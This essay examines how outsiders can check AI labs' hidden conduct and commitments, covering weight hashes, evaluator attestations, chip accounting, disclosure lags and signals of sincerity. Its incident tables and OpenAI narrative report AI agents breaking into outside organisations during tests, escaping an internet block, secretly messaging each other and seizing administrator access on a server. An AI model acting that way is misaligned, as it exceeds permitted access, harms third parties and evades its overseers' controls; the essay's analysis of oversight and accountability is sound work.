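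The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. A powerful unreleased model may please investors and alarm regulators, so a lab has a reason to mention it when it is about to sell shares and a reason not to when it is fighting a new law. If a lab says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such model, a disappointing one or a very good one.

More labs would disclose a capability if doing so had fewer downsides. CSET points out that a lab can choose how to reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it. A lab can prove a few things about a model without publishing the model.

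### Dating a file without revealing it

A lab can use a cryptographic hash, the kind of digital fingerprint suggested earlier for daily logs, to prove that it had a certain file by a certain date:

1. The lab runs the file that contains the model's weights through a public hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters.
2. It publishes the string somewhere it can't later change, such as a newspaper.
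3. When it wants to prove its claim, it releases the file or shows it to an evaluator.
4. Anyone with the file runs it through the same function. If the strings match, the lab had that file by the publication date.

This works because changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string or to reconstruct the file from the string. But if a lab hashed only the words "our model scored 71%", a rival could hash that sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and look for a match. So before hashing a short document, the lab adds a long random number to it and keeps the number secret until it wants to prove what it wrote.

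If Anthropic had published a hash of the first Claude in the spring of 2022, it could later have released the old weights for people to test. It can't create that evidence now, because a hash made today proves only that the file exists today.

Outsiders can't tell from a file's hash whether the file contains a model, let alone one that works, until somebody runs the file. A lab could also hash ten models and later reveal whichever one supports its claims.

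A hash can't prove that a lab has nothing stronger. Suppose Lab A hashes its best model and Lab B hashes its second-best. Each publishes one hash, which later checks out. Outsiders see the same thing from both labs, so the hashes give them no evidence about whether either lab has a stronger model. Publishing more hashes wouldn't help, because a lab could still leave out its best model.

### What an evaluator can attest

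An evaluator can check more of the five claims than outsiders can with a hash alone. It could match the weights to a published hash, test that model, check the logs to see who used it, and read the documents that record managers' decision not to release it. The evaluator could then publish a signed statement of its findings, so the lab would not have to show the public the weights or the documents.

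Real attestations have been much narrower. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to learn how much the model might speed up AI research, using five tasks and ten business days of remote access. It didn't try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Remote access lets an evaluator test whichever model answers the questions, but the evaluator can't tell from the answers whether that model is the file the lab hashed or the version its own staff use.

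An accurate attestation can also leave out a lab's most capable model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found the danger from automated research very low, and METR agreed in a review that covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In a footnote to the updated review, METR warns that neither document applies to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. METR had based an earlier version of the review on the report as it stood on 27 April, 20 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

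An evaluator would need even more access to say that no stronger model exists or is on the way. METR received forecasts for a future model in its autumn assessment, according to Mowshowitz. But it described its flow of information as "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express. METR could therefore report that it had seen evidence of several unreleased models, but it could not rule out others.

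### Counting the chips

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, so a monitor could look for hidden training by accounting for all of them:

1. Count the lab's chips from purchase records, rental contracts and visits to data centres.
2. Get the data centres' records of how many chips each job used, and for how long.
3. Match those records to the training runs, experiments and customer services that the lab has declared.
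4. Work out how large a training run could fit into the time that is left over.

The last step is a multiplication:

largest hidden run = unexplained chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs achieve 40% of that speed. Over a 30-day pause:

| Share of chips unexplained | Largest hidden training run |
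|---|---|
| 10% | About 10²⁵ operations |
| 1% | About 10²⁴ operations |
| 0.1% | About 10²³ operations |

If the records don't explain what 10% of the chips were doing, the lab could have hidden a training run about as large as the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A monitor who can explain the use of 99% of the chips can rule out a run of that size, but not one a tenth as large. This is the only one of the three methods that gives outsiders an upper limit on what a lab could have trained without telling them. It works only if step 1 found all the chips, and it could miss some if the lab rented them through another company.

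The records also have to describe the jobs correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. The 2026 pauses mostly concerned this kind of training, so total chip or electricity use wouldn't show whether OpenAI had kept its word. The monitor would have to check whether a job changed the model's weights.

Limiting computing power also doesn't necessarily limit what a model can do. A monitor who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the acceleration that METR found, because faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. A lab could make a model more capable with a better training method, or better software around it, using few additional chips.

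Still, a lab might not need to prove that it will hold back forever. Patell and Guest argue that a country's rivals may need to trust its restraint only until the strategic situation changes. A lab could similarly open its records for six months while governments negotiate rules or researchers test a new safeguard. It could then claim only that, between two dates, it trained no model at named data centres with more than a stated amount of computing power, which evaluators would have some chance of checking.

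## How long hidden conduct stays hidden

Outsiders who can't check a lab's conduct today might find out about it later. Victims notice break-ins, employees talk to journalists, and courts make companies hand over emails. If outsiders usually found out within weeks, they could judge a lab by its recent record and would have less need to inspect it.

The disclosure lag is the time between hidden conduct and the public learning about it. It consists of discovery time, which lasts until the lab learns about the conduct, and holding time, which lasts from then until the public does. Better monitoring shortens discovery time, but holding time depends mostly on what the lab chooses to disclose.

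### Five incidents from 2026

Most of these dates come from the companies' own statements. Where a company gave only a month, the lags are approximate.

| Incident | Happened | Lab knew | Public knew | Discovery time | Holding time | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | After 21 July | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 9 days at most | Anthropic |
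| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | May | July | 18 September | 2 to 3 months | At least 7 weeks | Journalists, then Google |
| OpenAI's agents get around an internet block | 26 May | One team, at about the same time | 26 August | Days | 3 months | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 55 days | At least 43 days | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI told the agency |
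| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (whose agents) | 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack fastest because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

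Victims often don't notice a breach. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic hadn't noticed either until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the public quickly, but by then the earliest breach was at least three months old.

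Google took longer to tell the public. Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, informed all the affected labs in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google said it didn't need to make an announcement because it had informed the three companies and Gemini had stopped itself each time. That reason is defensible, but Google had been one of the only AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Anyone who ranked the labs in August by their public incidents would have wrongly counted Google's record as clean.

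### Who has to know before "the lab" knows

A company can have evidence of a problem for weeks before anyone senior understands it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes three early signals. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server with administrator privileges. The responders took it offline and blocked some of the weaknesses, but the incident response leaders didn't grasp that the agents were communicating. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

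OpenAI concedes that some of the warning signs it saw before the Hugging Face breach could have triggered an earlier response. The public learned of them on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The Medicare breach became public in a similar way. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal and retrieved files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the prime minister told the public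 on 24 September (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). OpenAI therefore accounts for at least 29 days of the delay and the government for the other 14.

Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman early in September, and Altman didn't mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that Altman hadn't known about it then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. If so, even a completely honest chief executive couldn't have told the minister about it.

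Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its email still got an important fact wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), but its later public statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Kwon now thinks it is better to tell people early with partial information. Sending the email does count in OpenAI's favour, since Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

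### Decisions that surface through other routes

Managers know about their own decisions immediately, so the discovery time is zero and the entire lag is holding time. These decisions also rarely have a victim who might notice them, and the public usually learns of them from an insider or a lawsuit.

| Decision or view | Dates from | Public knew | Lag | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells staff, but not the public, that a hacker stole internal information | April 2023 | July 2024 | 15 months | Insiders spoke to a journalist |
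| OpenAI launches ChatGPT without telling its board beforehand | November 2022 | May 2024 | 18 months | A former director gave an interview |
| OpenAI's chief scientist accuses Altman of persistent lying, in a memo to directors | Autumn 2023 | 2025 | Up to 2 years | Journalists, then testimony in Musk's lawsuit |
| The same scientist tells OpenAI's other founders that it needn't always share its science | January 2016 | March 2024 | 8 years | OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawsuit |
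| Greg Brockman privately doubts that OpenAI can honestly claim to be committed to staying a nonprofit | November 2017 | January 2026 | 8 years | Papers from Musk's lawsuit |

The New York Times reported that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from staff discussions, but nothing from the systems where it builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They didn't inform the FBI because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Both reasons may have been sincere, but anyone judging OpenAI's security during the 15 months before the report lacked a very relevant fact that executives had shared at a meeting open to all staff. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time also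 gave departing employees a reason to keep quiet.

The facts about the 2023 board dispute came out gradually. WilmerHale's published summary gave few details. Helen Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, which journalists had described earlier that year. Outsiders could then see that at least one senior colleague had made serious written accusations before the dismissal, though the memo doesn't prove them true.

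Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, sued it for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. A lawsuit can produce evidence that no other route does, including private messages from when leaders made their promises. Sutskever wrote in his 2016 email that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, which someone who joined OpenAI that year because of its openness would have wanted to know.

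Litigation is a poor general method of uncovering hidden conduct, though. It requires a plaintiff with legal standing and a lot of money, and it reaches only documents relevant to the dispute. The sides can also settle before those documents become public. Each side publishes whatever helps it. OpenAI released the 2016 email to show that Musk had accepted its plans, and complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's notes out of context.

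Records requests can reveal hidden conduct faster. Time used one to obtain OpenAI's EU lobbying paper after nine months. But these requests cover only what a lab sends to a government.

### Why the known cases look quick

The incidents in the first table stayed hidden for an average of a little under three months. That average underestimates the usual delay before disclosure, because the table is missing anything from 2026 that will take three years to come out.

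A calculation shows how large this error can be. Suppose hidden events occur evenly over 12 months and take 24 months on average to become public. Suppose also that the lags are exponentially distributed, so an event that is still hidden has about a 4% chance of coming out in the next month, however long it has been hidden. An outsider counts the known cases at the end of the 12 months.

1. The chance that an event has come out within *a* months is 1 − e^(−a ÷ 24), where e is about 2.718.
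2. An event from the first day has had 12 months to come out, so its chance is 39%. For an event from the middle of the year the chance is 22%, and for one from a month ago it is 4%.
3. The events are spread evenly, so the share that is public is the average of this chance over every age from 0 to 12 months. That average is 1 − (24 ÷ 12) × (1 − e^(−12 ÷ 24)) = 1 − 2 × 0.393, or about 21%.
4. An event with a lag of *t* months can be public by the end only if it happened in the first 12 − t months. A one-month lag leaves 11 months in which the event could have happened, and an 11-month lag leaves only one. The number of known cases with lag *t* is therefore proportional to (12 − t) × e^(−t ÷ 24).
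5. If only the factor 12 − t mattered, the average lag of the known cases would be exactly 4 months. The other factor makes longer lags slightly rarer and brings the average down to 3.7 months.

The outsider therefore sees about a fifth of the events and thinks they take 3.7 months to come out, when the true average is 24. The same calculation for other true averages gives:

| True average lag | Share public at the end of 12 months | Average lag of the known cases |
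|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 57% | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 37% | 3.4 months |
| 24 months | 21% | 3.7 months |
| 10 years | 5% | 3.9 months |

The last column hardly changes once the true average passes a year, so an outsider who looks only at recent cases can't tell whether secrets last one year on average or ten.

The real lags won't follow this pattern exactly. Some events never come out, which makes the problem worse. Others come out in bursts, because one discovery leads to the next. Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's own alert led OpenAI to its agents, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its tests, and OpenAI's review of earlier activity turned up the Medicare breach. Without the July attack, several events in the first table might still be secret. The second table is no better as a sample, because people remember the cases that took surprisingly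 long to come out.

There is also direct evidence that the first table is incomplete. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so it could still find cases older than any in the table.

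### What a clean year is worth

Suppose sincere labs have no serious breach in a year and strategic labs have exactly one, which takes an average of 24 months to become public. At the end of the year, the breach is still hidden at 79% of the strategic labs. An observer who was 50% confident that a lab was sincere should be only 56% confident after a year without bad news. If nothing about that year has come out two years later, the observer can be 78% confident. Old records are therefore much better evidence than recent ones, but the lab may have new managers by the time a record is old enough to be informative, and it will certainly have new models.

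A long lag also weakens penalties. Suppose a strategic lab can gain 100 by hiding a breach until a decision six months away, such as a share sale or a vote on a new law, but would lose 300 if the breach came out before then. With an average lag of 24 months, the chance of exposure before the decision is 22%, so the expected loss is 66 and the lab hides the breach. With an average lag of three months, the chance is 86% and the expected loss is 259, so the lab doesn't hide it.

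A fine that comes after the decision can still deter a lab that expects to care about it, which is why ordinary companies obey many laws. But it can't undo a release or return stolen model weights. Outsiders who rely on late penalties are also assuming that the penalties will be imposed. OpenAI, for example, isn't expected to face any consequences for the Medicare breach, because its agent broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

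The Medicare case also shows how much can happen while a breach stays hidden. Between 12 August and 24 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Altman met the deputy prime minister of a country where the company was awaiting clearance for a large data centre. The public couldn't consider the breach when judging the release or the meeting.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

Labs and governments can fairly reply that these lags date from before anyone had rules for such incidents. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and has promised to notify victims at once. It now monitors models in training in real time, and it alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome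 a legal duty to report. In November the Australian government accepted a recommendation for compulsory reporting by a deadline, with some protection from penalties for companies that report on time. California and the EU already require labs to report certain incidents, and New York will from January.

These changes will probably shorten holding times. They do less to shorten discovery times, because a lab can't report a breach it hasn't found. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 58 days after the breach instead of 84.

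A duty to report can delay discovery, since a lab that must report whatever it finds has a reason to search less. A strategic lab might decide not to spend $15 million a month looking for its own offences. Protecting labs that report promptly reduces this incentive, and a law could also require labs to keep logs and search them.

The 48-hour alert is weak evidence of a trend, partly because it concerns notice to a victim and not to the public. Recent lags also look short whether or not disclosure has sped up, because any September incident that the public knew about by 6 October had a lag of five weeks at most. A fair test would compare incidents of the same age, for example by comparing the share of June's breaches that became public within three months with the same share for December's. That requires a nearly complete list, which OpenAI's review might provide. If OpenAI published the dates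 of the event, the discovery and the notification for each of its 100 or more cases, outsiders could calculate the time from event to discovery and from discovery to notification for at least one lab.

Reporting laws will do much less to expose management decisions. None of the deadlines would require a lab to publish a director's complaint about the chief executive or a founder's private doubts about the mission. Outsiders will still depend on insiders, journalists and the occasional lawsuit to learn about such matters, and may have to wait years.

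## Which commitments have separated sincere labs from others?

Hidden conduct can take years to come out, so people who have to judge a lab today rely largely on what it has promised or given up in public. Such an act reveals motives only if a strategic lab would lose too much by copying it. Five questions apply that idea to a real commitment:

1. Could outsiders see the lab carry it out, or did they only hear it announced?
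2. Did it cost the lab anything, going by what the lab expected at the time?
3. Would it have cost a strategic lab more than it gained?
4. Could the lab reverse it without anyone noticing?
5. Did rivals copy it?

The third question matters most, but nobody can answer it directly. The fifth helps answer it, because a lab's rivals face similar customers and investors. A commitment probably demanded little of the lab if rivals quickly matched it, and a lot if they had the chance and declined, though they may also have thought it pointless.

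| Commitment | Visible? | Cost to the lab | Costlier for a strategic lab? | Quietly reversible? | Copied? | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Small | No | Only in its details | Yes, widely | Almost none now |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Only the words | None until it had to pause | Yes, if binding | No; Anthropic dropped it openly | Yes, in words | Weak |
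| OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research | Only the announcement | Large, if kept | Yes, if kept | Yes | No | None; the reported breach counts against OpenAI |
| Anthropic's refusal of two military uses | Mostly | Large | Probably | Partly | No rival accepted a similar penalty | Fairly strong on holding to a limit, weak on catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's strict filters on biology questions | Yes | Moderate | Probably | No | Partly | Moderate |
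| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Yes | Small to moderate | Unclear | No | Rarely at the time | Weak |
| Amodei's call to slow down | Yes | Small | No | Yes | Yes, within a day | Almost none |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Only the announcement | Unknown | Unclear | Partly | Not yet | Weak unless an evaluator confirms it |

Reasonable people could rate several entries in the last column one step higher or lower. Anthropic appears most often because it claims more sacrifices for safety than any other lab, so there are more claims to test.

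### How safety frameworks stopped separating labs

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, though no law required it. The policy matched safeguards to capability levels, which gave critics a standard to hold the company to.

Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic (2026). In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish their own frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted such a framework by early 2026. By then California and the European Union had begun to require these frameworks.

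Publishing a framework became weaker evidence of sincerity as more labs did it. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2023, 30 of 100 sincere labs and five of 100 strategic ones would have published one unprompted. An observer who was initially 50% confident that a lab was sincere should then have been 86% confident after it published. Once 95 sincere labs and 90 strategic ones publish, that confidence should rise only to 51%. When the law makes all of them publish, it should stay at 50%.

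Anthropic wanted rivals to copy it in what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. To encourage this, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

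If he is right, labs adopt safety practices partly to win recruits, which is a strategic reason. That may be very good for safety, but the practices that spread this way will be the ones that strategic labs can adopt without sacrificing too much. A lab that succeeds in starting a race to the top no longer stands out for the practices others have copied, so it has to find something that requires a greater sacrifice.

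Labs can still differ in what their frameworks require, but a lab can loosen those requirements without withdrawing the framework. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its standard for protecting model weights to exclude sophisticated insiders, and it put the standard into effect the same month. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risks in question. That explanation is public and may be correct. Still, people who heard only that the standard was in effect wouldn't have known that Anthropic had just made it easier to meet.

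### The promise to pause

The original policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- One careful lab can't make AI safe alone. If it stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful research. Anthropic admitted that this situation hadn't arisen yet.
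- Danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the answer unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
- Governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness.
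- Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that passes its threshold of a twofold speed-up, but only under conditions that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. The policy requires no delay when at least one careless competitor is close behind, which is when a promise to pause would require the largest sacrifice and give outsiders the most evidence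 of a lab's sincerity.

The old promise was a weaker signal than it looked, because it would have constrained Anthropic only if the company had to pause, and it never did. The policy had always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They disliked the company giving up the old promise at first, but came to think it was better to admit the constraints than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

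Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wishes people would judge each revision on its merits. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that bad reasons shouldn't be enough to overturn a good policy, but that revising a policy shouldn't always be difficult. This approach is sensible, but it makes the policy useless as a signal, because a promise constrains a lab only if the lab has to keep it even when breaking it looks justified. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". By 8 July Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth numbered revision in less than five months.

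Dropping the promise is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than either side tends to claim. A strategic lab would want to escape the promise before it became burdensome, but it could also have kept the popular wording and used the ambiguous thresholds to avoid ever triggering it. Anthropic instead announced the change and took the criticism, which is modest evidence of its honesty. But the episode is also a reason not to rely on its future promises, since whatever reputation it lost didn't stop it from holding a record-breaking share sale nine months later.

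That autumn, after reading METR's report on Anthropic's research, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the new policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi. The policy compares progress with the 2018–2024 rate, but METR used a more recent baseline, so its result doesn't correspond exactly to the threshold. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy.

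At this threshold, the February version commits Anthropic to pursue goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding targets. Outsiders can at least see whether Anthropic claims to have met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one almost three months early by building an automated system that matched its paid outside testers at finding ways around its biological weapons filters. However, Anthropic set this goal itself and was also the one to judge whether it had been met.

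### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. A strategic lab would have found this very expensive to copy, because chips used for safety research can't also train or run products.

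In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's complaint about computing power when he left is consistent with that report. Outsiders can't confirm how much the team received, because OpenAI has not published its allocation records.

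The wording would have made the promise hard to check anyway. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people remember it as a fifth of everything. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then and owned two million by 2027, the promised 20,000 chips would have gone from 20% of its computing power to 1%, and OpenAI could still have kept the promise.

A lab improves its reputation as soon as it makes an announcement like this, but it has to give up the resources later, when outsiders can't see whether it does. The announcement would have been a much better signal if OpenAI had handed the chips to an outside trustee or published the team's share every quarter.

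OpenAI gave a number, whereas Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, a claim nobody could show to be false. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic said in November 2026 it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. That figure is more useful, but it doesn't show what share of the staff works on safety or how long the transferred employees will stay there. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals.

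### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, under an authority the government normally uses only against foreign adversaries. This endangered a $200 million contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

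Anthropic sued, and the courts have ruled differently. Later in March, a San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation. She said the government was free to stop using Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public, according to DW. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in a separate case in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's declaration, though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm". At a hearing in May, two of the appeals court's three judges questioned whether they could second-guess the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

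A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August. In September a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The lost contract was probably the smaller part of the cost. The administration planned to cut all ties with Anthropic, and companies that sell to the military had reason to avoid Claude too. The strength of the signal depends on the cost Anthropic expected, and it may not have expected so much when it first refused. But it knew the cost by March and still hadn't accepted the Pentagon's terms by August, which is better evidence than the original refusal. The lawsuit is very weak evidence, because almost any company would fight such a designation.

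Labs also have commercial reasons to hold out. AI researchers are scarce, and some would quit a company that helped build autonomous weapons. Customers may also like a supplier that stands up to a government. But these gains would have had to outweigh the risk of losing the whole federal market and many defence companies, so they explain the stand less well than they would explain a press release. If 60% of sincere labs and 20% of strategic ones would have held out, an observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic is sincere about these limits should become 75% confident.

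The stand does not by itself show that a lab cares about catastrophic risk. Both limits relate to dangers that safety-motivated labs describe, since mass surveillance could help a small group keep power and a fully autonomous weapon removes human control from a decision to kill. But someone who thought that AI would never turn against people could support both limits to protect civil liberties, and a lab could hold both and still train its models recklessly.

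The dispute is harder to generalise from because Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause. Refusing a customer cost Anthropic money, whereas a pause would have meant losing its place at the frontier, which its leaders think they need in order to do any good. The dispute gives outsiders good evidence that Anthropic will accept a financial loss, but no evidence that it would give up its place at the frontier.

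Outsiders also might not notice if Anthropic later loosened its two limits. If it dropped both, the Pentagon would probably announce it, but a small exception in a classified contract might stay secret for years.

### Filters that block biologists

Anthropic's refusal to answer many biology questions is a less famous sacrifice that passes the five-part test fairly well. Its models refuse them because the company wants almost no chance of helping someone make a weapon. Amodei says the filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces this statement as part of a long public reply to a critic.

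The losses occur because dangerous requests are rare. If customers send a million harmless biology questions and ten dangerous ones, a filter that wrongly blocks only 1% of the harmless questions will stop 10,000 of them to catch the ten. If the lab loosens the filter, scientists notice the improvement immediately, but a missed attack may never be discovered.

Outsiders can measure this commitment without Anthropic's help by sending the same harmless questions to several models every month. They would soon notice if Anthropic became more lenient. They couldn't find every weakness this way, but Anthropic can miss weaknesses too, and took eleven months to find a gap in its classifiers.

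The main commercial explanation for the filters is that a company might not survive if its chatbot helped with a biological attack. That gives every lab a reason to have them, and some of Anthropic's rivals have built similar ones, but it doesn't explain as well why Anthropic's should be much stricter. The filters are therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic cares about preventing this catastrophe, and weaker evidence that it cares about preventing others, such as losing control of a model.

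### Rules that bind the lab and its rivals

Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in passing SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one legislators passed. Anthropic could support the second claim by publishing its comments on the drafts. The letters it published on an earlier bill, SB 1047, supported some of its claims about that bill in the same way.

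A sceptic can reply that such rules also burden competitors. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a lab with $40 billion in revenue, but more than 3% for one with $600 million, which is just above the threshold for SB 53's strictest rules. The threshold spares start-ups from those rules, which weakens the objection. But a law can also favour a lab by requiring what it already does. Anthropic had already had a published safety framework for two years, so a requirement to publish one meant more work for any rival that hadn't.

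A sincere lab that believes one careful company can't make AI safe alone should also want the law to bind other labs, so support for SB 53 does little to distinguish sincere labs from others. Supporting a rule that stops a lab from doing something it has already planned would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

Amodei came closer to this in June 2026 with the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he says argued for giving the government power to block a model's release. That power would affect the leading labs first, but an essay doesn't oblige anyone to lobby for what it recommends. That autumn somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill would override important state laws and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. thezvi thought it wasn't clearly better than passing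 no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

When a lab's essay and its proposed legal text differ, the legal text is better evidence of what the lab wants, because a legislature might enact it. According to Mathur, Amodei proposes in his November essay that regulators should be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Outsiders can compare this proposal with the next draft Anthropic gives to Congress.

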